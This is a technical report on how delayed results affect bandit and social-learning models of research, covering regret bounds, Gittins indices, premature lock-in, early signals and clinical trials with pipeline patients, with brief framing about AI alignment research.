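# Delayed results in bandit and social-learning models of research, and what they imply for AI alignment

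## The choice between methods when results come late

Researchers often have to commit to a method before anyone can tell whether it works. Statisticians and economists study such commitments with bandit models, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and learns a little about an option each time they choose it. Philosophers of science have extended these models to communities in which each scientist also learns from colleagues' findings. In the basic models, the learner sees the result of each choice immediately, but in much research the results take longer. A cancer trial may need years to show a difference in survival. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, researchers work on methods for systems that nobody has built yet.

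Suppose a funder wants to protect citrus groves from a disease and knows of three methods: breeding resistant rootstock, treating the soil with microbes, and injecting the trees with a drug. Each spring the funder can pay for one field trial of one method. It takes five years to find out whether young trees will survive, so the funder learns nothing from the first trial until the sixth spring. The programme ends after the twentieth spring.

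In bandit terms each method is an *arm*, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that gave the models their name. Each spring's choice is a *round*, and the twenty springs over which choices count are the *horizon*. The five years between planting a trial and seeing its result are the *lag*, which modellers count in rounds. In the sixth spring the funder has the first trial's result and is waiting for four more, which are the *outstanding results*. *Exploitation* is backing the method that looks best so far, and *exploration* is paying for a method that looks worse because the funder might learn something from the trial.

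*Regret* is the payoff the funder loses by not having chosen the best arm from the start. Say the three methods save the trees in 60, 50 and 30 percent of trials. A funder who knew this would back the 60 percent method every spring and expect twelve successes. A funder who spent the first five springs on the 50 percent method and then switched would expect 11.5, for a regret of half a success. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes this for any number of rounds T as

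R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(a₁), μ(a₂) and so on are the average payoffs of the arms chosen in each round. Because the formula uses averages, bad luck does not count: a funder who backs the best method and has a terrible year has no regret.

### The problem without a lag

In the textbook version, the learner picks an arm, sees its reward immediately, and moves on to the next round. Slivkins adds two assumptions that make the problem difficult. The learner sees nothing about the arms they passed over, and each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. So the learner can only find out about the microbes by spending a spring on them, and cannot use that spring for the rootstock.

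The greedy rule is to try every arm once and then always pick the arm with the best average so far. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives a case where this fails with only two arms, one that succeeds 90 percent of the time and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time. With probability 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred, the good arm fails on its first try and the bad arm succeeds. The good arm's average is then zero, while the bad arm's average can never fall to zero because it includes one success, so the learner never tries the good arm again. The learner loses about 800 successes over a thousand rounds and about 1,600 over two thousand. One in a hundred is the minimum risk, because both arms can also fail on the first try and the bad arm can then succeed before the good one does.

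A greedy learner gets stuck because its mistake cuts off the evidence that would correct it. The learner therefore needs a way to get some of that evidence anyway. In the simplest scheme that Slivkins describes, the learner tries every arm a fixed number of times, then plays the one with the highest average for all the remaining rounds. More tries per arm make a wrong pick less likely but use more rounds on bad arms.

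Jedor and colleagues, however, defend the greedy rule for problems with many arms and a relatively short horizon. If many arms are nearly as good as the best one, a greedy learner soon finds one of these and stays with it, while a more careful learner is still trying out the others. For one family of such problems, their guarantee for the greedy rule is better than the guarantee for a near-optimal competitor until about 12,000 rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, but their simulations point the same way. Research on a hard problem seems to meet only the second condition. Its horizon is short, perhaps a few dozen rounds, but a field usually has only a handful of serious methods, and there is no particular reason to think most of them are nearly as good as the best.

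### The Gittins index

In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones published an exact answer to how much a learner should explore in one version of the bandit problem. For each arm, the learner finds the smallest sure payoff they would accept instead of continuing with the arm. That payoff is the arm's *Gittins index*. Taking the arm with the highest index in every round maximizes the expected payoff. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

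When two arms have the same estimated success rate, the index is much higher for the one that has been tried less. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) tabulates the index for arms that either succeed or fail, with a learner who values a success in the next round at 99 percent of a success now. An untried arm has an estimated success rate of 0.5 and an index of 0.87. An arm with five successes and five failures has the same estimate but an index of only 0.65. Even an arm with three successes and one failure, which has a higher estimate, has an index of 0.85, so the learner should try the untried arm first. The untried arm might be excellent, and if it is not, the learner can drop it after a few rounds, provided results arrive quickly.

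A funder may find the related Pandora's box problem more familiar. The learner pays to open boxes and at the end keeps the contents of just one, much as a funder pays for several trials and finally adopts one method. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the learner already has an open box worth 10, and two closed boxes each cost 1 to open. The safer box holds 14 half of the time and otherwise nothing. The long shot holds 18 one time in five and otherwise nothing. If the learner could open only one more box, the safer box would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But the learner can open both, so it is better to start with the long shot, which gives an expected total of 11.4 after costs, against 11.3 for starting with the safer box. The indices rank the boxes in this order, at 13 for the long shot and 12 for the safer box. The difference is small here, but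 Scully and Terenin point to other cases where looking only one step ahead does arbitrarily worse.

The theorem behind the index, as Villar and colleagues state it, requires an infinite horizon with later payoffs discounted, a learner who works on at most one arm at a time, and arms that stay unchanged while the learner works on something else. A lag breaks the last condition. If the funder plants a rootstock trial and then turns to microbes for four springs, the rootstock result arrives in the meantime and changes what the funder knows about rootstock. The index may still be useful with a lag, since Scully and Terenin give several problems in which it is no longer optimal but still performs very well. But the existing proof doesn't cover lags, so theorists need a new one.

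Most work on delays starts from a different family of rules, which rank each arm by its upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate equal to the arm's average payoff so far plus a margin that shrinks as results come in. But Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that for arms with normally distributed payoffs, the Gittins index of a very patient learner is close to an upper confidence bound.

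### Many scientists who see each other's results

In the citrus example a single funder decides everything, but in most fields each scientist picks their own method. Philosophers of science model this as a network of bandit learners. Each scientist has beliefs about how well each method works, and in each round works on the method they currently think best. They then see their own result and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

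Every scientist in this model is greedy, but the community can still explore because scientists with different beliefs try different methods. If one scientist favours rootstock and another favours microbes, both methods get tested and both scientists see all the results. But if a run of misleading results wins everyone over to the same method, nobody tests the others, and the community is stuck like the greedy learner with the unlucky first draw. In this report, *premature lock-in* means that a community settles on an inferior method because it has stopped testing the better one.

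Peptic ulcers are the standard historical example, and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) uses them to motivate its model. Early in the twentieth century, some physicians blamed bacteria for ulcers and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 an influential but flawed study persuaded the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Research on the bacterial theory, which was correct, largely stopped until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

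*Transient diversity* protects a community from this. It is diversity that lasts long enough to test the options and then gives way to consensus. Zollman found in his simulations that diversity can also last forever, in which case the community never converges on the truth. Transient diversity differs from *early diversity*, which only means that scientists pursue several methods at once before there are results to rank them by. A field can start with five methods and abandon four of them before testing them adequately.

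Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) make the strongest general claim for transient diversity in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*. They review bandit networks and several other kinds of model, including searches over rugged landscapes of solutions and games in which players combine ingredients into better and better potions. They conclude that anything that prolongs the diversity of solutions improves the solution a group finally agrees on, but that the group takes longer to reach it. This holds across a surprisingly wide range of models, but in all of them the problem is well specified, everyone agrees on how good a given solution is, and team members share what they know. Smaldino and colleagues also say that the principle tends to fail when the problem is easy enough for trial and error or when team members' incentives diverge.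 They judge groups only by the quality of the final answer, but a funder with twenty springs also has to consider when the answer arrives, because even a very good answer in the nineteenth spring leaves only two springs in which to use it.

### Three delays

The evidence in this literature that slow communities end up with better answers may not apply to a field whose experiments take five years. "Slow" can mean at least three things, and most of the evidence is about two of them.

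A *sharing delay* is the time between one scientist getting a result and colleagues seeing it. The soil scientist learns in the sixth spring that the microbes worked, and the rootstock breeder reads about it in the eighth, a sharing delay of two years. Smaldino and colleagues count slow or intermittent contact among the causes of transient diversity. In James March's 1991 model of organisations, for example, firms did better when individuals adopted the firm's shared beliefs more slowly. In the potions game, a population that split into small groups with occasional contact did better than one in which everyone saw everything immediately.

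A *switching delay* is the time between concluding that another method is better and moving to it. The breeder believes the microbe paper but has a greenhouse full of seedlings and two doctoral students who know nothing about microbes. The breeder's slowness keeps evidence about rootstock coming in, which matters if the microbe result was a fluke. Smaldino and colleagues list a psychological version, a reluctance to adopt other people's solutions unless they are much better, and count it as helpful too.

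A *lag* is the time between trying a method and observing its result. During a lag nobody learns anything new, including the scientist who planted the trees. Under a sharing delay, by contrast, scientists in different places learn from different evidence, so their beliefs can drift apart and keep several methods in use. During a lag, scientists who choose by their beliefs alone carry on with whatever they already favoured, so a lag tends to preserve the mix of methods a field began with. If half the field began on rootstock and half on microbes, that split lasts through the five-year lag, and if everyone began on rootstock, everyone stays on it. This is inferred from how the network models work, not from an experiment that included lags. It suggests that the findings about slow sharing and slow switching do not automatically apply to late results.

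All three delays can occur together, and they look alike from outside because in each case the field keeps doing what it was doing. But they need different remedies. Publishing faster shortens a sharing delay and grants for retraining shorten a switching delay, but neither shortens the wait for the result itself, such as the time a tree takes to grow.

### What a lag could change

In the citrus example, suppose the funder starts with the 30 percent method because it looked best on paper. Each spring spent on it yields 0.3 fewer successes on average than the 60 percent method would. With a five-year lag, the funder loses 1.5 successes over the five springs before any result can prompt a change, and better information could prevent a loss of up to 4.5 over the remaining fifteen. With a fifteen-year lag, the funder loses 4.5 successes before the first result arrives, and better information could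 prevent a loss of at most 1.5 after that.

A longer delay affects the value of early diversity in two opposing ways. It makes an early mistake slower to correct, which seems to be a reason to spread the first trials over several methods. But it also leaves less time to use the results of those trials, which is a reason to choose the method that currently looks best.

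## A single learner whose results arrive late

A delay does surprisingly little harm to a single learner when the horizon is long and each method's success rate stays the same. The main theorem comes from *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013), which adapts bandit rules designed for immediate results to results that arrive late. The theorem is less reassuring for a funder whose horizon is only twenty years, or for one who mainly wants to know which method to recommend at the end.

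### Counting only the results that have arrived

The best-known of the rules they adapted, called UCB1, uses upper confidence bounds. In round t the learner computes for each arm

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where s is the number of results they have from that arm, and then picks the arm with the highest total. The square root is the margin that shrinks as results come in.

To handle late results, Joulani and colleagues change only the average and s, which now include just the results that have arrived.

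Suppose it is round 100, and the learner has tried rootstock 60 times and microbes 39 times. Results have arrived from 50 of the rootstock trials, with 30 successes, and from 10 of the microbe trials, with 5 successes. Adding the average and the margin gives 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03 for rootstock and 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46 for microbes, so the learner picks microbes. If all 99 results had arrived with the same averages, the totals would have been 0.992 for rootstock and 0.986 for microbes, and the learner would have picked rootstock. The 29 microbe trials still in the ground don't narrow the margin until their results arrive, so the learner adds another to them.

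Extra trials like this one are what a lag costs. Write Δ for an inferior arm's *gap*, the difference between its average payoff and the best arm's, and G for the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. Up to constants, the learner's regret over T rounds is at most the sum, over all the inferior arms, of

ln T / Δ + G × Δ

The first term is the regret without a lag, and the second is the regret the lag adds. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the first term is about 92. The second term is 20 with 200 results outstanding and 500 with 5,000 outstanding. A learner who chose the worse arm in every round would have a regret of 1,000.

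These figures show how the two terms grow, but they are not forecasts. With the theorem's exact constants, the part that does not depend on the lag is 8 ln T / Δ + 3.5 Δ, or about 737 in this example. Adding 500 for the outstanding results gives a limit of 1,237, which is more than the learner could possibly lose. So the theorem guarantees nothing here when half the results are outstanding, even with 10,000 rounds.

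Joulani and colleagues also explain why the lag adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, with an argument that works for almost any bandit rule. The learner chooses arms using a rule designed for immediate results. When the rule picks an arm, the learner checks for a stored, unused result from that arm. If there is one, the learner feeds it to the rule, which then picks the next arm. If there is none, the learner keeps trying the same arm until a result from it arrives. The rule therefore always gets a result before its next choice, and because all results from an arm come from the same distribution, it does not matter which trial a result came from. The learner may try an inferior arm more often than the rule picked it, but the excess is never larger than the largest number of results outstanding on that arm at any one time. Each excess trial adds that arm's gap to the regret.

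This is why theorists now measure lateness by the number of outstanding results rather than by the longest lag. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) gives an example in which the first result takes all T rounds to arrive and every other result arrives immediately. The longest lag is T rounds, but at most one result is ever outstanding, and the learner loses almost nothing from the delay.

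When the learner starts one trial per round and the lag is fixed, the two measures agree, so the citrus funder never waits for more than five results at once. A funder who planted ten trials every spring would wait for fifty. Outstanding results also accumulate when a medical trial keeps enrolling patients while doctors are still following earlier ones, and automated research could raise the number much further without making any single experiment slower. If lags vary at random, the maximum number of outstanding results is somewhat higher than the average lag. For an average lag of 200 over 10,000 rounds, the expected maximum is at most about 305 by Joulani and colleagues' formula.

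### What to do while waiting

With many arms, what the learner does while waiting starts to matter. Joulani and colleagues' bound has a lag term for every inferior arm, so delay can add about nine times as much regret with ten arms as with two. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that learners who follow upper confidence bounds can actually incur this regret, so the lag terms are not just the result of a loose proof. Such a learner always picks the arm that looks most promising, and bad news about that arm can take a full lag to arrive. In the worst case, the learner spends a full lag on each inferior arm in turn.

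Lancewicki and colleagues study an alternative called *successive elimination*. The learner tries all the surviving arms equally often, and drops an arm once its optimistic estimate falls below another arm's pessimistic one. To collect m results from each of K arms with a lag of d rounds, this learner needs about K × m + d rounds, because the waits for different arms overlap. A learner who follows upper confidence bounds might need K × (m + d). With ten arms, a lag of 200 and twenty results per arm, successive elimination needs about 400 rounds, while following upper confidence bounds might take as many as 2,200.

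Upper confidence bounds are optimal without a lag, so the lag here gives a learner a new reason to spread early trials over several methods. Spreading them improves the worst case, but a learner who happened to start with the best method would not need to do it.

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) extends the improvement to lags that follow no pattern. In its bound, the lag adds regret of G times the average gap, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas in Joulani and colleagues' bound it adds G times the sum of the gaps. With ten arms, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and 200 outstanding results (G = 200), the added regret falls from 180 to about 18. An earlier lower bound shows that no rule can do much better. This answers a question that Joulani and colleagues acknowledged leaving open in 2013, when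 they could not prove that the added regret they found was unavoidable for bandits.

### Forty rounds and a lag of twenty

Few research programmes have 10,000 rounds. Suppose the learner has 40 rounds, two methods that succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time, and a lag of 20 rounds. The learner can lose at most 4 successes on average, by choosing the worse method every time. The formula without constants gives an upper limit on this loss of about 39 successes, and the exact theorem gives almost 300.

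This failure comes mostly from the short horizon. Even without a lag, the exact bound would be lower than the worst possible loss only if the gap were above 0.9, meaning that one method almost always worked and the other almost never did. With a lag of twenty, the bound is uninformative for every gap.

The learner makes the first twenty choices without any results. The first result is available for the choice in round 21, the second for the choice in round 22, and so on until the twentieth, which is available for the last choice. The results of the second twenty trials arrive too late to affect any choice, so the learner can only ever use results from the first twenty. If all of those trials were on rootstock, the learner would reach round 21 with no results on microbes, and a microbe trial started then would report after the last round. The learner can therefore compare the two methods only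 if the first twenty trials include both.

However, spreading the early choices across both methods does not help much here. Suppose the learner alternates between the methods for twenty rounds, then follows whichever has the better average. By the last choice they have ten results on each method. The 60 percent method has more successes 59 percent of the time, the two are tied 16 percent of the time, and the 50 percent method is ahead 25 percent of the time. Over all forty rounds the learner loses about 1.8 successes on average, compared with 2 for a learner who picks a method at random and never switches. With a gap this small, ten late results on each method are too few to improve the remaining choices much.

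### Payoffs that change while the learner waits

Everything so far assumes that a method's success rate stays the same. In citrus, the disease might adapt to the drug, or a run of warm winters might change which rootstock does best. Theorists cover such cases with the *adversarial* model, in which an arbitrary process, not necessarily a hostile one, fixes every arm's payoff in every round before the learner starts. Regret in this model compares the learner with the single arm that did best over the whole horizon.

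The adviser argument fails in this model because the learner may learn nothing about an arm in round 250 from its result in round 50. Joulani and colleagues instead let several learners take turns. With a lag of 200, there are 201 learners, and each sees the result of its last choice before its next turn. But they do not share what they learn, so over 10,000 rounds each has to learn the whole problem in about 50 turns, and in this version the lag multiplies the regret.

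Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, analyse a single learner who picks arms at random according to weights and adjusts the weights whenever a result arrives. Their limit on the regret is of the order

√((K × T + D) × ln K)

where K is the number of arms and D is the sum of all the lags. With a fixed lag of d rounds, D is d × T, so the lag's share of the regret grows with the square root of the horizon. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, leaving out the logarithm, the regret is about 141 without a lag and about 1,421 with a lag of 200. Over 40,000 rounds it is about 283 without a lag and 2,843 with one. When payoffs are stable, by contrast, the same lag adds about 20 at either horizon. The lower bound for fixed lags has the same form apart from the logarithm, so a better rule would not make this cost go away.

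A few extremely late results increase regret less than the formula suggests. Thune and colleagues let the learner ignore any result that takes longer than a chosen threshold. Each ignored round adds at most 1 to the regret, and the learner no longer has to allow for extreme delays when deciding how strongly to react to new results.

A learner seldom knows in advance whether payoffs will be stable. Schlisselberg and colleagues' 2025 rule handles both cases, and up to logarithmic factors it matches the best possible regret in each. The learner starts with successive elimination, as if payoffs were stable, but still tries eliminated arms occasionally, because otherwise they would never find out that one had improved. If the results conflict strongly enough with stable payoffs, the learner switches to a rule built for the adversarial case. The occasional trials guard against a version of premature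 lock-in that the basic bandit model does not include, in which a field correctly rejects a method that later becomes the best one.

### Lags that depend on the arm or the result

Methods also differ in how long their results take to arrive. Uneven lags are fairly harmless if a trial's lag is unrelated to whether it succeeded. Lancewicki and colleagues show that the extra loss from the delay then depends on the median lag, the time by which half of the results have arrived. A learner can therefore do well even if some results never arrive. If a quarter of them never did, the learner would need more trials, but only by a constant factor.

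Delays do much more harm when successes and failures take different times to report. Suppose that rootstock trials show failure within two years but success only after five, while microbe trials do the opposite. After three years every rootstock result is a failure and every microbe result is a success, whichever method is better. Lancewicki and colleagues' learner widens its confidence bounds to allow for what the missing results might be. The extra loss from delay then depends on nearly the slowest results. With a gap of 0.1, it is roughly the time by which 97.5 percent of the results have arrived, rather than the median time that is enough when delays don't depend on the outcome. They also prove a similar lower bound, smaller by a factor of the gap.

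*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) compares these cases with *linear bandits*, in which each arm is a combination of features and a result on one arm gives information about every arm that shares its features. This is closer to a real research field than separate arms are, since a trial of resistant rootstock with microbes also teaches the funder something about rootstock alone. When lags are independent of payoffs, the loss in payoff from the lag is no larger than with separate arms. When lags depend on payoffs, the loss grows with the square root of the number of features, so sixteen features make it about four times as large. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth, up to logarithmic factors.

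In some problems the lag is itself the loss. When choosing a route through a network, for example, a slow route gives a larger loss and takes longer to report it. With separate arms, a learner can limit the extra loss from delay to the average lag of the best arm, because once it has found that arm it does not need to wait for results from the others. In linear bandits the extra loss can be as high as the longest possible lag, even if the best arm reports immediately.

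Methods can also vary continuously, as the dose of a drug does. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2026) studies this case, assuming that similar doses have similar payoffs. The learner tries a few widely spaced doses, drops the ranges that do poorly and tests the rest at closer spacing. Up to logarithmic factors, the lags add at most the square root of their sum to the learner's loss. For a lag of 200 over 10,000 rounds this is about 1,400, the same size as in the adversarial model, even though payoffs here are stable. For a short list of distinct methods with stable payoffs, theorists have shown that lag adds only a small loss that does not grow with the number of rounds. They have not shown this for continuous choices with arbitrary lags.

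### When only the final choice matters

Regret counts the payoffs of the trials. This makes sense for a doctor whose trial patients need treatment, but the citrus funder's trial plots hardly matter compared with the groves that will adopt the winning method. If 10,000 growers follow the funder's advice and use a method that is worse by 0.1, about 1,000 extra groves die. Over the twenty trials, the same gap produces a regret of at most 2.

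The measure for this situation is *simple regret*, the gap between the best arm and the arm the learner finally recommends. A learner can have low regret during the trials and still make a poor recommendation, because it keeps regret low by avoiding the arms that look worse, which leaves few results for checking whether they really are worse.

A lag also affects the two measures differently. In the example with 10,000 rounds and a lag of 200, the learner has 9,800 results when they make the final choice, so the lag hardly matters by either measure. In the example with 40 rounds and a lag of 20, they have only 20 of the 40 results, and the other 20 trials are no more useful for the final choice than if the learner had never run them. The learner can wait 20 more rounds for the rest, but the regret formula counts only what the learner loses in the trials, not how long the growers go without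 advice.

Grover, Markov and colleagues (2018), in *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback*, count the waiting time. Their learner tries to find the best arm with a chosen level of confidence as quickly as possible. It samples the arms evenly, accepts or rejects an arm once the confidence bounds are far enough apart, and stops when no arm is undecided. If the learner can run only one experiment at a time, the upper bound on the total time is the usual number of trials multiplied by the longest lag, whereas for a learner who starts a trial in every round, the lag only adds to the regret.

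How much the delay hurts depends on how many experiments the learner can run at once. Suppose a reliable comparison takes sixty trials and each trial takes five years. Run one after another, the trials take 300 years. If the funder plants one trial each spring without waiting for earlier results, the last result arrives in the 65th spring. Planting all sixty at once takes five years, but then the funder cannot drop a hopeless method halfway and give its plots to a better one. Spending more can remove most of the waiting, but not the five years that a single trial takes.

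The funder may not need to find the best method, only a good one. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) argues that researchers understand the goal of returning a good arm much less well than that of identifying the best arm. Many papers claim to bound simple regret but actually bound the probability of missing the best arm. That bound is useless when there are fewer trials than arms, because the learner cannot try every arm once. A long lag can put a field in the same position. A funder with eight methods and a deadline six springs away might plant a trial of a different method every spring, but would have results from only the first trial by the sixth spring.

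### Early signals

The learner may not have to wait for the final result if it has an *early signal*, an observation that arrives sooner and correlates with that result. For example, a tree's leaves after one year might indicate whether it will survive for five years.

Grover and colleagues tested how much time early signals save in two problems. In the first, the learner looked for the fast-charging schedule that gives a battery the longest life, and the early signals were measurements taken during each test. In the second, the learner tuned the settings of an optimization program, and the early signals were the program's partial results. When the learner ran one experiment at a time, early signals cut the total time by an average of 15.6 percent for the batteries and 80.8 percent for the program. When it ran several at once, they cut the time by 20.7 and 87.6 percent.

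Grover and colleagues allow each arm's signals to be systematically too high or too low by an unknown amount. The learner estimates this error by comparing the signals with the final results of finished trials. But the error has to stay constant for each arm, and the learner can't estimate it until some trials have finished.

Signals are even more valuable when the world is changing. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) starts from an extreme case in which payoffs change abruptly as often as results arrive. Each result is obsolete by the time the learner sees it, so without signals the learner can learn nothing. In the paper's example, a service recommends books whose popularity changes quickly. The service sees immediately whether a customer downloads a book, but finds out only much later whether the customer read it. The paper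 assumes that a customer who downloads a book goes on to read it with a fixed probability. The service can then estimate current download rates from recent data and, because the reading probability doesn't change, estimate that probability from all its old data.

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how much depends on this link. In their model the learner picks an arm, immediately sees one of S possible signals, and sees the loss d rounds later. The arm affects the loss only through the signal. If the link from signals to losses can change arbitrarily, the best achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

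√((K + d) × T)

which is exactly what the learner would get by ignoring the signals. If each signal always leads to losses from the same distribution, it is

√((K + min(S, d)) × T)

so signals help when there are fewer of them than rounds of lag. With four arms, three signals, a lag of 200 and 10,000 rounds, the first formula gives about 1,428 and the second about 265. Remarkably, it makes no difference whether the link from arms to signals is stable. These are worst-case rates, so signals might still help in some problems with an unstable link, but no guarantee covers them.

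The learner exploits a stable link between signals and losses by recording the losses that follow each signal. Once the record for a signal contains at least d losses, the learner stops waiting for the result after that signal and uses the average recorded loss, adjusted slightly downwards, in its place. The learner therefore waits out the full delay only while still learning what losses tend to follow each signal.

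Esposito and colleagues' simulations match the theory. With four arms, three signals and lags of 50 to 200 rounds, a learner who used the signals had much lower regret than one who ignored them. With eight arms and a lag of 100, the advantage shrank as the number of signals rose from four to twelve. With fourteen signals and a lag of only four rounds, using the signals was worse than ignoring them, because learning what they meant took longer than waiting for the results. A more cautious learner, who used the signals only once the accumulated waiting was large enough, avoided this loss.

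For the citrus funder, the link between green leaves and survival has to be the same over time and for every method. Trees with green leaves after a year must survive as often in the fifteenth spring as in the first. A new strain of the disease that kills trees without yellowing their leaves would break the link. The link would also differ between methods if the drug kept leaves green without curing the tree. Green leaves would then predict survival less well on injected trees than on resistant rootstock, and a funder who pooled the records would overrate the drug. Esposito and colleagues rule out such differences by assuming that the arm affects the loss only through the signal. Grover and colleagues' model allows for them, since each arm has its own error, but the funder then has to wait for finished trials of every method.

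The number of possible signals matters too. Three leaf conditions would be few enough for a five-year lag. A detailed laboratory report on each tree would contain more information but be a worse signal in this model, because every report would be different and the funder would have to learn separately what each one meant. To use the reports, the funder would first have to sort them into a few categories.

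Even a perfectly stable link helps little over a short horizon if the learner has to discover it during the programme. In the example with 40 rounds and a lag of twenty, the learner would need twenty recorded losses for a signal before they could rely on it, but only twenty results arrive by the end of round 40, spread over all the signals. Vernade and colleagues' bound contains a similar start-up term, roughly the number of signals times the lag, which is about 63 rounds for three signals. With so few rounds, the learner gains from an early signal only if they already know what it predicts, for example from older trials where the trees' survival is already known.

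## Medical trials whose outcomes take years

Patients who need treatment now keep arriving while doctors wait to learn whether a treatment works, so doctors have to choose treatments for many people before the first outcomes come in. Trial statisticians call patients whose results are still outstanding *pipeline patients*.

Statisticians have worked out how a planner who cares about every patient should run such a trial. Economists have studied which trials companies actually run and found that companies avoid questions that take years to answer more than such a planner would.

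### Beliefs, the pipeline and the patients still to come

Until the 1980s, bandit models of clinical trials assumed that doctors learn how long each patient survives before treating the next one. *The Two-Armed Bandit with Delayed Responses* (Eick, 1988) dropped this assumption. In its model, patients arrive one at a time, and doctors choose between a standard treatment, whose average survival time they know, and a new one, whose average they don't. Each patient on the new treatment has the same unknown chance of surviving every further period, and doctors want to maximize the total survival time of everyone treated.

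Before each choice, the doctor needs to know what the results so far suggest about the new treatment, how many patients are left to treat, and how many people who received the new treatment are still alive. The number still alive matters only in models where results are delayed. Eick calls these surviving patients an "information bank", because evidence keeps coming from them whatever the doctor does next. Patients on the standard treatment don't count towards the bank, since doctors already know how well it works.

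*Two-armed Bandits with Delayed Responses* (Eick, 1985) works through a case with two patients. At the start, the doctor expects either treatment to give one further period of life on average. The first patient gets the new treatment and has a one in three chance of surviving the first period. The doctor's estimate for the new treatment rises to two periods if the patient survives and falls to half a period if the patient dies. The second patient therefore gets the new treatment if the first survived and the standard treatment if the first died, and can expect 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 1⅓ periods instead of one. If the second patient arrived before the first period was over, the doctor would have learned nothing and the gain would be zero.

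A lag also changes the order in which a doctor should try treatments. Without one, a doctor who gives up on the new treatment never goes back to it, because the doctor learns nothing new from patients on the standard treatment. With a lag, the doctor can switch to the standard treatment, wait to see how the patients in the bank do, and return to the new treatment if they do well. Eick proves that if the bank is empty, and the doctor either counts all patients equally or discounts later ones at a constant rate, the doctor should try the new treatment immediately or never.

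When the bank is very large, the doctor should give the next patient whichever treatment looks better, because so much evidence is already on its way that one more experimental patient would add almost nothing. *Strategies for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem With Delayed Responses* (Eick, 1985) shows that the advantage of giving the next patient the new treatment is the difference in that patient's own life expectancy plus the value of having one more patient in the bank. This value is never negative, and it goes to zero as the bank grows, though not smoothly. In some of Eick's examples, the new treatment is the right choice when the number of living patients is even and the wrong one when it is odd, up to a bank as large as one likes. So the best strategy is not always to explore until the bank reaches a certain size and then stop.

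### Fewer patients left to benefit

A simpler example shows how much a lag reduces exploration. Suppose a hospital will treat 100 patients, one after another. The standard treatment cures half of patients. The new treatment cures either 70 percent or 30 percent, and the doctors think there is a 40 percent chance that it cures 70 percent, so they expect it to cure 46 percent. They give the new treatment to the first patient, give the standard treatment to everyone who arrives before the result is known, and then give the rest whichever treatment looks better.

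Giving this patient the new treatment loses 0.04 cures on average, the difference between 50 and 46 percent. Every patient who arrives after the result gains 0.02 cures on average, because the doctors will switch if the first patient recovers. If the result comes before the second patient arrives, 99 patients can benefit and the hospital's net gain is about 1.9 cures. If 50 patients arrive during the wait, only 49 can benefit and the net gain is about 0.9. If 97 arrive, the net gain is zero.

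The doctors could also try the new treatment on several patients at the start. The best number is 13 if the results are ready as soon as the last of them is treated. It falls to 9 if 50 more patients arrive before the results are complete, to 4 if 80 do, and to 2 if 90 do. The expected gain in these four cases is 5.4, 2.1, 0.5 and about 0.15 cures.

In *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure*, Williamson, Jacko and Jaki (2022) simulated trials of 75 patients using a more realistic design. A computer works backwards from the last patient to find which treatment each patient should get to cure the most people in the trial. Each patient gets the recommended treatment with 90 percent probability and the other with 10 percent. The design also penalises ending the trial with fewer than about 12 patients on either treatment.

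In the main example, one treatment succeeds in half of patients and the other in a tenth. When results were immediate, 83 percent of patients got the better treatment. This fell to 73 percent when each result arrived 25 patients late, and to about 60 percent with a delay of 50 patients. With a delay of 75, the doctors chose every treatment before seeing any result, so half the patients got the better treatment, as they would have if treatments were assigned by coin toss.

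Delays that vary at random did much less damage. Even when the average delay was 100 patients, longer than the whole trial, about 67 percent of patients got the better treatment. In this simulation, a result has the same small chance of arriving at every step, so some results arrive very early. By the time doctors have treated 40 patients, about seven results are in, which is enough to be useful when the treatments differ this much. Williamson and colleagues say that trials don't usually work this way, since most check each patient at a fixed time after treatment.

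The delay improved the trial's ability to show which treatment was better. With a delay of five patients, and without the 90 percent rule and the penalty, the design gave 91 percent of patients the better treatment. But so few patients received the worse one that the trial had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference at the end. With a longer delay, the doctors had less chance to adapt, so the two groups stayed closer in size and the comparison became more reliable. The simulations assume that somebody waits for all the results before analysing them.

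The early patients split evenly in these simulations only because the design's starting assumptions favor neither treatment. If they had favored one, the design would have given it to about 90 percent of patients until the first results arrived.

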